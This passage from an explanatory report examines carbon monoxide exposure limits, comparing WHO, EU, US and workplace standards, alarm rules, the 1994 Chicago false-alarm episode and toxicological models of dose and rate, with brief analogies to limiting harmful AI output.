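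This could mean that carbon monoxide at these levels is harmless and only indicates how much exhaust is in the air. Or nitrogen dioxide could be a better marker of traffic, so that the statistical analysis attributes some of carbon monoxide's real effect to it. The angina trials support some role for carbon monoxide, since the gas alone affected the heart, though at much higher doses. WHO's 1.9% probably includes some harm from other pollutants, but the data can't show how much.

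The limit has a problem whether carbon monoxide or exhaust as a whole causes the heart attacks. If carbon monoxide causes them and there is no threshold, it also causes them on days below 4 mg/m³. COMEAP, the UK government's advisory committee on air pollution, warns against treating any of the 2021 values as a level below which there is no harm. If exhaust as a whole causes them, a limit based on city air may not apply to a kitchen with a faulty boiler, where the mix of gases is different. WHO still applies the limit indoors, although Lee and colleagues excluded studies limited to indoor or workplace exposure.

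The percentile causes another problem indoors. Outdoor air varies with weather and traffic, so a city that rarely exceeds 4 mg/m³ is usually well below it. Carbon monoxide from a leaking stove may vary much less. If the leak holds a home at 3.9 mg/m³ every day of the year, the home never exceeds the limit, but its annual mean is nearly three times the 1.33 mg/m³ in WHO's calculation. On WHO's figures, its residents would have about 5% more heart attacks all year instead of on three or four days. If every home in the city with 2,000 heart attacks a year were like this, there would be about 100 extra a year instead of one. Only an annual limit would cover such a leak, and WHO has none for carbon monoxide.

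### One set of limits, two kinds of evidence

WHO did not re-evaluate the three shorter limits in 2021, but it stated that they remain valid and listed them separately from the new 24-hour value. National bodies can easily obscure that distinction. The German Environment Agency, for example, publishes all four limits in a single row. *Carbon monoxide as an indicator of indoor air quality* (Salthammer, 2024) describes WHO's guidelines as "toxicologically and epidemiologically based", which is true of the four limits together but not of each one.

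The limits can still work together. Suppose someone spends eight hours at the eight-hour limit of 10 mg/m³ and the other sixteen at 1 mg/m³. Their average for the day is 4 mg/m³, which is the current 24-hour limit. Under the 2010 limit of 7 mg/m³, the other sixteen hours could have averaged 5.5 mg/m³. By lowering the 24-hour limit, WHO reduced how much exposure may follow eight hours at 10 mg/m³, without changing the eight-hour limit.

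When a room exceeds the one-hour limit, a doctor can test the blood of the people in it to find out whether their COHb has passed 2%. No test can identify which heart attacks carbon monoxide caused on a day when a city exceeds the 24-hour limit. The harm is visible only as a slightly higher number of heart attacks across many people. WHO tolerates a few such days a year but makes no similar allowance for the shorter windows.

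The studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed used daily averages, so they can't show whether the extra heart attacks come from rush-hour peaks, the day's total, or both. WHO's 24-hour window therefore reflects how researchers recorded exposure as much as how the body responds to it.

Anyone setting limits on harmful AI output would probably face the difficulties of the 24-hour limit at every time window, because AI output has no obvious equivalent of COHb, a measurement that links exposure to injury in one person. A developer would have to compare counts of harmful outputs with counts of incidents, try to rule out other causes, and decide openly how much extra harm to tolerate and how often.

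## Who enforces the limits, and what happens when one is exceeded?

Nobody enforces the WHO limits, which are only advice to governments. A limit becomes enforceable only when a legislature or agency writes it into a rule that specifies who measures the air and what they must do when a reading is too high. Legislatures and agencies often change the numbers, and the time they allow for a response ranges from a few minutes to several years.

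### Outdoor air

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2881* (2024) uses two of WHO's numbers, 10 mg/m³ over eight hours and 4 mg/m³ over 24 hours. For the eight-hour limit, national authorities calculate a running average every hour, and the day's highest average must stay within the limit. The environmental group AirClim notes that the 24-hour limit is new in EU law. This limit is looser than WHO's because a place may exceed it on 18 days a year, while WHO allows only three or four. Governments must write the directive into national law by 11 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2881* (2024). They must meet the 24-hour limit by 2030.

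After an exceedance, the authorities have to write a plan to end the exceedances within about four years. They have up to two years from the end of the year when the limit was exceeded to finish the plan. People can also sue. EUR-Lex's *Cleaner air for Europe*, an official summary of the directive, mentions a right to compensation for people whose health suffers because the authorities intentionally or negligently broke their obligations.

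The US limits are older. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set them in 1971 at 35 ppm over one hour and 9 ppm over eight hours. It has kept them through three reviews, most recently in 2011, according to EPA's *Timeline of Carbon Monoxide (CO) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. The one-hour limit is equivalent to 40 mg/m³, slightly looser than WHO's 35 mg/m³.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a place may exceed each US limit once a year, so whether it passes depends on its second-highest reading. Officials round the averages to whole numbers before comparing them with the limit, so an eight-hour average of 9.4 ppm counts as 9 and passes. If a place fails, EPA designates it a nonattainment area and the state has to submit a plan to lower the level. No part of the country is a nonattainment area for carbon monoxide today.

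Neither the EU nor the US has outdoor limits for all four WHO averaging periods. The EU has none for 15 minutes or one hour, and the US has none for 15 minutes or 24 hours.

### Workplaces

In US workplaces, the employer measures exposure. OSHA's limit is 50 ppm averaged over an eight-hour shift. According to the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation, a worker exposed to that level for the whole shift would finish with a COHb of about 6% at rest or 7% in moderate exercise, around three times WHO's maximum.

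For most industries, OSHA limits only the eight-hour average for carbon monoxide, not exposure over shorter periods. An hour at 400 ppm followed by seven hours of clean air averages 50 ppm, so it complies, although a resting worker would reach about 10% COHb by the end of that hour.

A ceiling or a short-window limit closes that gap. NIOSH recommends a ceiling of 200 ppm, but its recommendations are binding only if a regulator or an employer adopts them. The University of Pittsburgh's *Carbon Monoxide Gas Alarms and Detection Systems* (2026), a campus safety manual, lists that ceiling and a level of 1,200 ppm at which everyone must leave immediately. California law sets a 200 ppm ceiling and a shift-average limit of 25 ppm. The EU's workplace limit values are 20 ppm over eight hours and 100 ppm over 15 minutes, and member states must take them into account when setting their own.

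| Rule | Averaging window | Value | Exceedances allowed | Who measures | What an exceedance requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU outdoor air | 8 hours | 10 mg/m³ (9 ppm) | None | National authorities | An air quality plan within two years |
| EU outdoor air, from 2030 | 24 hours | 4 mg/m³ (3.5 ppm) | 18 days a year | National authorities | An air quality plan within two years |
| US outdoor air | 1 hour | 35 ppm (40 mg/m³) | One a year | Mostly state agencies | A state plan to meet the limit |
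| US outdoor air | 8 hours | 9 ppm (10 mg/m³) | One a year | Mostly state agencies | A state plan to meet the limit |
| OSHA | 8-hour shift | 50 ppm (55 mg/m³) | None | Employer | Better ventilation or changed work where feasible, otherwise respirators |
| California workplaces | 8-hour shift | 25 ppm (29 mg/m³) | None | Employer | As for OSHA |
| California workplaces | None (ceiling) | 200 ppm (229 mg/m³) | None | Employer | As for OSHA |
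| EU workplaces | 8 hours | 20 ppm (23 mg/m³) | Set nationally | Employer | Lower exposure, under national rules |
| EU workplaces | 15 minutes | 100 ppm (117 mg/m³) | Set nationally | Employer | Lower exposure, under national rules |

### A standard is not an alarm

The outdoor limits are planning standards. Officials use a year of readings to decide whether an area met the limit, then make changes that take effect slowly, such as to the kind of boiler builders may install or the exhaust a new car may emit. Suppose carbon monoxide in a European city stays at 12 mg/m³ for eight hours on a still winter day. By the next evening, residents have cleared most of the gas from their blood. The resulting plan may not be ready for another two years, and it won't help anyone who had a heart attack that day.

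This is a sensible way to deal with traffic, which changes over decades, but it doesn't help with a blocked flue. An alarm has to go off while the exposure is still happening, based on a few minutes or hours of data, and someone has to know in advance what to do when it does. The EU directive sets alert thresholds of this kind for nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide, particles and ozone, but not for carbon monoxide.

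Acting on a burst of harmful AI output while the total is still small requires an alarm. WHO's carbon monoxide limits can help in choosing which time windows to monitor, but they include no instructions for responding when a limit is exceeded. Two other schemes do, and both base the response on the carbon monoxide level.

### Emergency episodes

In the United States, state plans must keep carbon monoxide from reaching what the Code of Federal Regulations calls significant harm levels: 125 ppm over one hour, 75 ppm over four hours and 50 ppm over eight. Each plan needs at least two stages below these levels, each with a public announcement and a set of emission cuts. *Appendix L to Part 51* of the Code provides a model that states can choose to copy.

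The table shows the model's three stages and the significant harm levels. The COHb column gives values calculated with the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation for an adult who starts at 0.8%, first at rest and then in moderate exercise.

| Stage | Carbon monoxide | COHb at the end | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 ppm over 8 hours | 2.1 to 2.3% | No open burning; incinerators run only from noon to 4 p.m.; factories begin to cut back; drivers should avoid unnecessary trips |
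| Warning | 30 ppm over 8 hours | 3.8 to 4.5% | Incinerators stop; factories cut back further; drivers must share cars or use public transport |
| Emergency | 40 ppm over 8 hours | 5.0 to 5.9% | Most factories, shops, offices and schools close; nobody may drive except in an emergency and with police approval |
| Significant harm | 50 ppm over 8 hours | 6.1 to 7.4% | None; the earlier stages exist to prevent it |
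| Significant harm | 75 ppm over 4 hours | 6.2 to 8.8% | None |
| Significant harm | 125 ppm over 1 hour | 3.7 to 6.0% | None |

The first measures cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. A false alert prevents some bonfires and a few car journeys, whereas a false emergency shuts down the city. That is probably why the alert can start at less than a third of the eight-hour significant harm level.

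Starting a stage depends on the weather as well as the reading. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rule for air pollution episodes*, which covers Indian reservations in the Pacific Northwest, an EPA official may declare an emergency when any one monitor reaches 40 ppm over eight hours, or when the official expects it to. The weather must also make the level likely to continue or return within 24 hours. The official can therefore act before the threshold is crossed, and can hold off if wind is about to clear the air. In the model rules, when conditions improve, the area drops to the next stage down instead of straight to normal.

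All three stages in the model use an eight-hour window, which is a weakness because the average can hide a short, dangerous peak. Suppose a traffic jam under still air produces 125 ppm for one hour, and the other seven hours average 3 ppm. That hour reaches the significant harm level, but the eight-hour average is only about 18 ppm, which is enough for an alert but well below the warning level. Based on the numbers alone, the city would be asking drivers to skip unnecessary trips after the harm the scheme exists to prevent had already happened.

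The San Diego County Air Pollution Control District's *Rule 127. Episode Criteria Levels* (1991) avoids this by setting its stages separately for two time windows. Stages 1, 2 and 3 begin at 40, 75 and 100 ppm over one hour, or at 25, 45 and 60 ppm over four hours. The same traffic jam would reach the stage 3 concentration, but officials must also expect the level to last at least another hour before they declare that stage. Of the carbon monoxide rules described here, this comes closest to a full grid, with several windows and several levels of response for each.

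Such a grid can still have gaps. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *California air pollution emergency plan*, EPA listed faults in the episode rules for the Los Angeles area. The local agency had no criteria to protect people from the eight-hour significant harm level, and no way to put its plans into effect if a stage 2 or 3 episode had not been forecast.

Illinois adopted its episode rules in 1970, and the Illinois Pollution Control Board's *35 Illinois Administrative Code Part 244* (2021) still includes an appendix of required emission cuts. Rules like these now rarely apply to carbon monoxide, because a city that stays below 9 ppm over eight hours will not reach 15 ppm.

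### The alarm in the hallway

Household alarms apply the same idea on a much shorter timescale. The usual standards are UL 2034 in the US, from the safety-testing organisation UL, and EN 50291 in Europe. Both require an alarm to sound sooner at higher concentrations and prohibit it from sounding too early.

| Standard | Concentration | Must stay silent for at least | Must sound within |
|---|---|---|---|
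| UL 2034 | 30 ppm | 30 days | No requirement |
| UL 2034 | 70 ppm | 60 minutes | 240 minutes |
| UL 2034 | 150 ppm | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| UL 2034 | 400 ppm | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| UL 2034 | Rising by 16 ppm a minute to 480 ppm | 19 minutes | 30 minutes |
| EN 50291 | 30 ppm | 120 minutes | No requirement |
| EN 50291 | 50 ppm | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
| EN 50291 | 100 ppm | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
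| EN 50291 | 300 ppm | No minimum | 3 minutes |

The European standard is stricter at high concentrations and has a narrower gap between the earliest and latest times an alarm may sound. It requires an alarm to sound within three minutes at 300 ppm, while a UL alarm may take up to 15 minutes even at 400 ppm.

UL's rising test covers rapid build-up, such as from a generator running in a garage, which the tests at fixed concentrations miss. In 2004 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency for household products, recommended adding rules on rapid build-up. In the test, carbon monoxide rises by 16 ppm a minute, and the alarm has to sound between 304 ppm, reached after 19 minutes, and 480 ppm, reached after 30.

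The UL times, like WHO's shorter limits, come from a COHb criterion, but UL's is much higher. UL's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Considerations for Code Authorities* gives it as 10%. By the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation, a resting adult would have about 6% COHb after four hours at 70 ppm, 4% after 50 minutes at 150 ppm and 3% after 15 minutes at 400 ppm. With moderate exercise, the levels would be about 8%, 6% and 6%. Healthy people are therefore well below 10% when the alarm sounds, but people with heart disease may already be at levels that bring on chest pain sooner. UL (2024) describes the alarm's purpose as sounding before people lose the ability to react to the danger.

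Alarms seem to meet the standard quite reliably. Earlier tests by the Gas Technology Institute found that about 30% of its sample malfunctioned straight out of the box, but *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Conformance Testing to UL 2034* (Brookman, 2014) reported better results from CPSC's tests of newer models. All 48 alarms from four of the newer models sounded within the permitted times. They took 69 to 159 minutes at 70 ppm, 19 to 30 at 150 ppm, and four to seven at 400 ppm. Nearly all sounded in the first half of the permitted range.

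A resident can silence a carbon monoxide alarm by pressing a button. If the gas is still at 70 ppm or more, the alarm must sound again within six minutes, according to *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023), a guide to changes in the standard from the testing company Intertek. Nothing obliges the resident to leave. The legal duty is to have an alarm, and the City of Chicago's *Carbon Monoxide Alarms for Your Home* lists fines of $500 to $2,000 a day for building owners who don't provide one.

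### Chicago, December 1994

In December 1994, soon after Chicago made carbon monoxide detectors compulsory, a layer of warm air settled over colder air and trapped car exhaust near the ground. The city's fire department answered 1,851 detector calls in 24 hours, according to Montagna's *Responding to CO Detector Activators*. Leer's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Activations* puts the total at about 3,500 over 48 hours, with three people hospitalised for possible poisoning.

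The best data come from the suburbs. *Night of the Sirens* (Bizovi, Leikin and colleagues, 1998) covers all 777 detector calls to 17 suburban fire departments between July 1994 and January 1995. Together, the departments received three calls on a typical day, but 69 on 21 December and 128 on 22 December. Over the whole period, about 70% of the readings that firefighters took in homes were 10 ppm or lower. The departments judged 31% of the calls to be false alarms and never found the cause of another 51%. People reported feeling ill in fewer than 5% of the calls.

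The detectors were responding at least partly to real pollution. Some early models used a gel that absorbed carbon monoxide and released it again much as haemoglobin does. The gel took between two and 48 hours to clear in fresh air, so a low level of the gas could set off the alarm if it lasted long enough. On 22 December the outdoor air averaged 3.89 ppm, or about 4.5 mg/m³, which was nearly five times the average for the period and above WHO's present 24-hour limit. Residents and firefighters could do nothing about outdoor pollution when an alarm went off.

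Other places had similar trouble. Los Angeles had more than 3,300 calls during a foggy spell in December 1995. In Minneapolis, calls to the gas company rose from 5,000 to over 21,000 in three winters, and This Old House's *Invisible Peril* reports that the company's inspectors found nothing wrong four times out of five. Fire departments and gas companies complained that they had less time for real emergencies. After an inversion on Long Island, Newsday's *Weather trips carbon monoxide detectors* raised the concern that frustrated owners would start ignoring their detectors.

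UL changed the standard twice in response to problems like these. From October 1995, manufacturers had to make the gel detectors less sensitive and fit every new detector with a silence button. Under the new instructions, people were to call the fire department only if someone had symptoms, though Montagna suspected that they would call anyway. From October 1998, alarms had to stay silent for 30 days at 30 ppm and for an hour at 70 ppm (UL, 2005). Some early detectors had sounded after eight hours at 15 ppm.

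False alarms continued. In Massachusetts, the City of Cambridge's *Working Smoke and Carbon Monoxide (CO) Alarms are Essential Safety Tools* (2025) counts 398 alarm calls in 2024, of which 80 involved carbon monoxide in the building. One in five is about the same share as in Minneapolis thirty years earlier. The two cities aren't closely comparable, but making alarms less sensitive doesn't necessarily raise the share that are real. Still, Cambridge's firefighters could manage the calls, which came about once a day.

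### What the alarms now ignore

To reduce calls, alarms stay silent at levels that WHO considers harmful. A UL alarm must stay silent for a month at 30 ppm, which is about 34 mg/m³, almost exactly WHO's limit for one hour. Someone who lives at a steady 29 ppm would settle at a COHb of 4 to 5%, more than twice WHO's maximum.

The alarm's digital display doesn't warn users of low concentrations either, because UL 2034 doesn't allow it to show any concentration below 30 ppm. At 29 ppm, it reads zero. In a CPSC pilot survey, 85% of users believed that an alarm sounds whenever carbon monoxide is present.

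Heating engineers have complained for years about when carbon monoxide alarms have to sound. *CO Detectors Still a Long Way From Right*, in the trade publication ACHR News, objects that a UL alarm never has to sound at 30 ppm and can take four hours to sound at 70 ppm, although the same manufacturers sell alarms that meet the stricter European standard.

The most detailed case for change is the National Carbon Monoxide Awareness Association's *Petition to Promulgate Consumer Product Safety Standard* (2024). Charon McNabb founded the association after a decade of low-level poisoning that doctors repeatedly misdiagnosed. The association asks CPSC to require an alarm after one hour at 30 ppm or 30 days at 15 ppm, and a display accurate to within 3 ppm even at low levels. It argues that the episodes in Chicago and Los Angeles no longer justify the high thresholds, because US carbon monoxide emissions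 have fallen to about a third of their mid-1990s level and the same inversion today would trap much less gas.

That argument is fairly convincing for outdoor air. It is a weaker answer to UL's other reason for ignoring low levels, which is that properly installed and maintained appliances can produce them. A gas oven on a holiday afternoon could hold a small kitchen at 30 ppm for an hour, and the fire department would again be called to homes where people were cooking dinner. The 30-day rule would also catch little. A steady 15 ppm is more than four times WHO's 24-hour limit, and the household would breathe it for a month before getting a warning.

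The proposal for the display is stronger, because showing a number on a screen doesn't wake anyone or bring out the fire department. It also needs no new technology, since one popular alarm already records peaks down to 11 ppm and shows them when the owner presses a button. Canada's standard permits displays below 30 ppm. CPSC's *Office of the Acting Chairman to meet with the National Carbon Monoxide* (2026) announced a public meeting with the association for March 2026.

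For now, the outdoor standards don't apply inside American homes, the workplace limits protect only employees, and the alarm doesn't sound below 30 ppm. A stove that keeps indoor air at 5 mg/m³ all year exceeds WHO's 24-hour limit every day without breaking any federal air limit or setting off the alarm.

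## When does the rate of exposure matter as well as the total?

A stove that leaks all year and a heater that fills a room in ten minutes need separate limits only if the rate of exposure affects the harm it does. Toxicology's simplest rule for combining concentration and time implies that it doesn't. Carbon monoxide follows that rule closely for exposures of up to about an hour, but not for those that last most of a day.

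### Haber's rule

The German chemist Fritz Haber compared the poison gases of the First World War by multiplying the concentration of each gas by the time it took to kill an animal. He treated the product as a constant for each gas:

C × t = k

Here C is the concentration, t is the duration and k is the cumulative exposure that produces a given effect. *Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide*, a study of honeybees, explains that if the rule holds, halving the concentration doubles the time needed to reach the same number of deaths. In that case the rate doesn't matter, and a single limit on the total would be enough.

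Lethal exposures to carbon monoxide seem to fit the rule well. The National Research Council's *Carbon monoxide* lists five exposures that the British Standards Institution considered lethal in fires, from 40,000 ppm for two minutes to 1,500 ppm for an hour. The concentration falls by a factor of 27 across the list, while the total rises only from 80,000 to 90,000 ppm-minutes. But three of the five have exactly the same total, which suggests that someone used the rule to calculate some of them.

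### When concentration counts for more than time

Many gases do more harm at high concentrations than Haber's rule predicts. The usual correction, which toxicologists credit to Wil ten Berge and colleagues (1986), puts an exponent on the concentration:

Cⁿ × t = k

If n is 1, this is Haber's rule. If n is greater than 1, a short, intense exposure is worse than a long, weak one with the same total. For example, 10 mg/m³ for eight hours and 320 mg/m³ for 15 minutes both come to 80 mg/m³-hours. With n = 2, Cⁿ × t, which toxicologists call the toxic load, is 800 for the long exposure and 25,600 for the short one, or 32 times as much. With n = 3, it is 1,024 times as much. A load 32 times as high doesn't mean 32 times as many casualties, because both loads could be too small to hurt anyone, or both could be lethal.

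A threshold also makes the burst count for more than the eight-hour exposure. *Reduced Life Expectancy Model for Effects of Long Term Exposure* credits an early version to Warren, who subtracted a harmless concentration C₀ before multiplying by time, which gives (C − C₀) × t = k. If C₀ were 5 mg/m³, the eight-hour exposure would count as 40 mg/m³-hours and the burst as almost 79. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* combines the threshold with the exponent, and shows that the resulting formula follows if the effect develops at a rate that rises as a power of the concentration above the threshold.

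Some poisons depart from Haber's rule in the opposite direction. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids* describes experiments in which Druckrey and colleagues gave animals carcinogens and found that time mattered more than concentration. Their formula, C × tⁿ = k, puts the exponent on time, with n equal to 2 or more. With n = 2, the eight-hour exposure in the example has 32 times the load of the burst. This can happen when a poison binds to its target permanently, because damage from the first day still has effects on the last. If the poison slowly comes off its target, the exponent on time can be below 1, and the burst is once again more harmful than the eight-hour exposure.

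A short, intense test is therefore not always the cautious choice. The honeybee study found that a fungicide had cumulative toxicity, which the standard ten-day test had missed.

### Clearance

Clearance is the other reason why rate can matter. While someone is breathing in a pollutant, the body is also getting rid of it, and a slow exposure gives the body more time to do so. The simplest description treats the body as one well-mixed container, or compartment:

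dX/dt = aC − kX

X is the amount in the body above its natural level, a is how readily the body takes the pollutant up, and k is now the fraction it clears per unit of time. For a constant concentration and a starting amount X₀, the solution is:

X(t) = (aC ÷ k)(1 − e^(−kt)) + X₀e^(−kt)

The first term comes from the new exposure and rises towards a final level of aC ÷ k. The second is what remains from earlier exposures. Both change with the same half-life, 0.693 ÷ k. The linear Coburn-Forster-Kane equation is a version of this model.

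When the exposure is much shorter than the half-life, 1 − e^(−kt) is almost equal to kt, so the new amount in the body is about aCt, which is Haber's rule. When the exposure is much longer than the half-life, the amount settles at aC ÷ k, which depends on the concentration but not on the time. Exposures in between cause most of the difficulty in setting limits for carbon monoxide.

Saltzman (1996), in *Assessment of Health Effects of Fluctuating Concentrations Using Simplified Pharmacokinetic Algorithms*, turned the model into a calculation that a gas meter could do as it takes readings. After each reading, it updates an "effective" concentration Y, which is proportional to the amount in the body:

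new Y = F × C + (1 − F) × old Y

F is the fraction of the remaining gap that the body closes in one step. With hourly readings and a half-life of 4.2 hours, F is 0.152. Saltzman and a colleague, Fox, had tested the model by exposing rabbits to carbon monoxide levels that rose and fell in waves lasting from 37 minutes to nearly five hours. In the two runs that the 1996 paper shows, the predicted COHb matched the blood samples within experimental error.

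Saltzman then compared several eight-hour exposures that all averaged 9 ppm. If the concentration is steady and the person starts with no carbon monoxide in the blood, Y reaches 6.6 ppm. If the concentration climbs hour by hour from 2 to 19 ppm, Y reaches 8.1 ppm. With the same eight hourly values in a mixed order, Y peaks at about 7.2 ppm. An eight-hour average doesn't reflect these differences, although the peak in the body is almost a quarter higher in the second case than in the first.

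### The same total at five speeds

Here is the total of 80 mg/m³-hours at five rates of exposure. The COHb values come from the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation, with the same parameters as the earlier calculations for the WHO limits, for an adult who starts at 0.8% COHb.

| Exposure | Peak COHb at rest | Peak COHb in moderate exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 320 mg/m³ for 15 minutes | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 80 mg/m³ for 1 hour | 2.4% | 3.6% |
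| 20 mg/m³ for 4 hours | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 10 mg/m³ for 8 hours | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3.3 mg/m³ for 24 hours | 0.8% (no rise) | 0.8% (no rise) |

Spread over eight hours, the exposure keeps carboxyhemoglobin in the blood below WHO's maximum of 2%. The same total exposure in 15 minutes raises even a resting adult's level above 2%, and raises an active adult's level into the range where heart patients in the angina trials developed chest pain sooner.

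The difference between 15 minutes and an hour is small, especially at rest, when the half-life is about four hours and the body clears little in either case. Delivering all 80 mg/m³-hours in a single minute would still give a COHb of only about 2.6% at rest and 4.3% in exercise. This agrees with the experiment by Tikuisis and colleagues, in which one-minute and five-minute sessions with equal totals raised COHb by nearly the same amount.

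The National Research Council's emergency levels follow the same pattern. *Carbon monoxide* gives the concentrations that would raise an adult's COHb to 4% after each of five exposure times.

| Duration | Concentration (mg/m³) | Total (mg/m³-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 480 | 80 |
| 30 minutes | 170 | 85 |
| 1 hour | 95 | 95 |
| 4 hours | 38 | 152 |
| 8 hours | 31 | 248 |

Under Haber's rule, the last column would be constant. It is nearly constant for the first hour, but by eight hours the total has tripled. Fitting ten Berge's formula to these values gives an n of about 1.1 between ten minutes and an hour, and about 3.4 between four and eight hours. Clearance can therefore look like a steep response, and an exponent measured over one range of durations may be wrong for another. Extending the first-hour fit to eight hours would give a concentration of about 14 mg/m³ instead of 31,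 though that error is at least on the safe side.

Pan and colleagues describe a simulation that compared two exposures with the same total, 10,000 ppm for five minutes and 1,250 ppm for 40 minutes. The body took longer to clear the gas after the slower exposure, probably because carbon monoxide also moves from the blood into muscle, which a one-compartment model ignores.

### Clearance alone doesn't make a burst worse

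A higher peak matters only if the peak is what does the harm. Suppose instead that harm builds up in proportion to COHb multiplied by time. In the one-compartment model, adding up X over the whole episode, until the body is clear again, gives:

total of X over time = (a ÷ k) × total of C over time

The result no longer depends on the speed of the exposure. With the parameters used here, each row of the first table produces about 11 percentage-point-hours of extra COHb, whether the rise is high and brief or low and prolonged. Haber's rule would hold, even though the body clears the gas throughout.

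A burst does more harm than the same total exposure spread out only if harm rises more than proportionally with the level in the body, or starts only above some threshold. The level at a given moment clearly matters for heart patients, because they get chest pain when they exert themselves while their COHb is high. For other chemicals, the peak may be a poor guide. Andersen (1987), who modelled styrene and methylene chloride, argues that peak blood level is generally not the best basis for adapting limits to unusual work schedules. But his model covers shifts of four to 16 hours, so it doesn't settle how to treat a 15-minute peak.

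### What the WHO limits allow in total

The four WHO limits allow totals of 25, 35, 80 and 96 mg/m³-hours over their full windows. A 15-minute burst may therefore use only about a quarter of the day's allowance, and an hour's exposure only a little over a third. If the 15-minute limit allowed all 96 mg/m³-hours, COHb could reach 2.9% at rest and 4.8% in moderate exercise.

The first three totals rise with time because, in the model, a longer window allows more clearance. The fourth comes from the heart attack studies, so anyone who applied the ratio of 25 to 96 to another hazard would be copying the result of two unrelated decisions.

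The model gives a way to derive a limit for short exposures from one for long exposures. Saltzman starts with the US eight-hour limit of 9 ppm and asks what one-hour concentration would bring Y to 9 ppm in someone who began with no carbon monoxide in their blood. The answer is 9 ÷ F, which is about 59 ppm for someone sitting, 28 for light work and 19 for hard work. (The paper prints 43.4 for the first, apparently an error.) By this criterion, the US one-hour limit of 35 ppm protects people who are sitting but not those who are working.

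### Matching the window to the half-life

Air-sampling instruments average their readings too. The University of British Columbia course notes *Sampling Strategies* (2015) distinguish filters, which average over the whole sampling period, from direct-reading meters, which respond gradually and give most weight to recent air. The body is more like a direct-reading meter, since it is always taking in the pollutant and expelling it.

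The industrial hygienist S. A. Roach used this in 1966 and 1977 to work out how long an air sample should last. Averages from samples lasting 2.88 half-lives (2 divided by the natural logarithm of 2) vary as much as the level in the body does, assuming that the concentration fluctuates at random from moment to moment. Longer samples smooth out peaks that would affect the level in the body, while shorter ones pick up peaks that the body would smooth out. For severe, fast-acting effects, Roach recommended samples of between a tenth and a half of the half-life, as a safety margin.

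The table applies both rules to three substances. The half-lives for chlorine and lead come from Saltzman.

| Substance | Half-life | Window that varies as the body does | Window for severe, fast effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Under 20 minutes | Under 1 hour | At most 2 to 10 minutes |
| Carbon monoxide, moderate exercise | 2.1 hours | 6 hours | 13 minutes to 1.1 hours |
| Carbon monoxide, rest | 4.1 hours | 12 hours | 25 minutes to 2.1 hours |
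| Lead in soft tissue | 30 days | 86 days | 3 to 15 days |

WHO chose its shorter windows to match common kinds of exposure, but they fit Roach's rules fairly well. Eight hours is between the two matching windows for carbon monoxide, and 15 minutes and one hour are both short enough to catch a dangerous peak in at least one of the two cases. A 24-hour average is too long to show how COHb varied during the day. For lead, even a full day's sample says little about the level in the body, which reflects weeks of exposure.

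Saltzman reached a similar figure by a different method, comparing how much of each fluctuation remains after averaging with how much remains after entry into the body. He found that averaging over less than a quarter of the half-life loses nothing biologically significant. For carbon monoxide, a quarter of the half-life is about an hour at rest and half an hour during exercise.

With readings that frequent, a meter could report Y and compare it with a single limit. This would also catch the faulty boiler that holds a room at 35 mg/m³ for two hours, an exposure that meets all four WHO limits. For an active adult with no carbon monoxide in the blood at the start, Y would reach about 17 mg/m³, above the roughly 14 mg/m³ that keeps COHb at 2%. The drawback is that choosing the right F requires an assumption about how hard the person is breathing, which a plain average does not need.

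The relevant half-life may be that of the damage rather than the pollutant. In Saltzman's hypothetical example, the pollutant has a half-life of 4.2 hours, but the body takes 24 hours to repair half the damage. A worker has the same eight-hour exposure five days in a row, so each day counts the same under an eight-hour limit. The peak level of the pollutant in the body is almost the same each day, but the peak damage more than doubles between the first day and the fifth because the body can't repair all of it overnight.

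All of these methods need a half-life, which can be measured for a gas but is much harder even to define for harm from AI output.

### Are short limits any use against slow harm?

Stephen Rappaport, an exposure scientist, argued that because the body smooths out peaks, a 15-minute limit adds little when a disease takes years to develop, and that employers should control each worker's long-term average exposure. *Assessment of concentration peaks in setting exposure limits for air contaminants* (1987) gives this some support, since it found too little toxicological data to justify short-term limits for most substances.

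OSHA used similar reasoning for asbestos in 1986. It set an eight-hour limit but no short-term one, because it had no evidence that a dose received in a short time does more harm than the same dose spread over a day (a "dose-rate" effect). Opponents challenged the decision in court.

Hewett (1996), in *Interpretation and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chronic Disease Agents*, accepts that average exposure is usually the best guide to the risk of chronic disease. However, employers can rarely measure a long-term average, because they and inspectors measure one shift at a time and often have only a few measurements for any one worker. He therefore treats the limit like a factory's quality-control limit. If single shifts rarely exceed it, the worker's long-term average must be well below it.

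OSHA had already made a similar choice for benzene. It considered limiting the average over a 40-hour week or a longer period, but rejected both as too hard for inspectors and employers to apply. Hewett also warns that comparing an average of several shifts with a single-shift limit weakens the protection, even if the numerical limit stays the same.

This is a good defence of daily limits, but it doesn't show that a 15-minute limit is also useful. Rappaport, Tornero-Velez and Symanski (1998) continued the dispute with a reply to Hewett. In *Misinterpretation and Misuse of OELs*, Hewett (2007) called some of the early criticism of single-shift testing "not entirely convincing", but credited it with making people think harder about sampling.

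Asbestos provides a better argument for short limits. In 1988, after an appeals court sent the question back, OSHA added a limit of 1 fibre per cubic centimetre over 30 minutes to its eight-hour limit of 0.2. If a worker's only exposure is one half-hour job a day, the eight-hour limit alone would allow 3.2 fibres per cubic centimetre during that job. The 30-minute limit cuts that worker's permitted total by more than two-thirds. A short limit can therefore reduce slow harm even if the rate makes no difference, because some people get their whole exposure in bursts.

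### When only the total matters, and when a ceiling is necessary

The total alone is enough when harm is proportional to the dose in the body and the damage is permanent, or takes much longer to repair than the period in question. It is also nearly enough when all exposures are short compared with the half-life. For a resting adult and a single episode of carbon monoxide exposure lasting up to an hour, a limit on concentration multiplied by time would work almost as well as the 15-minute and one-hour limits together.

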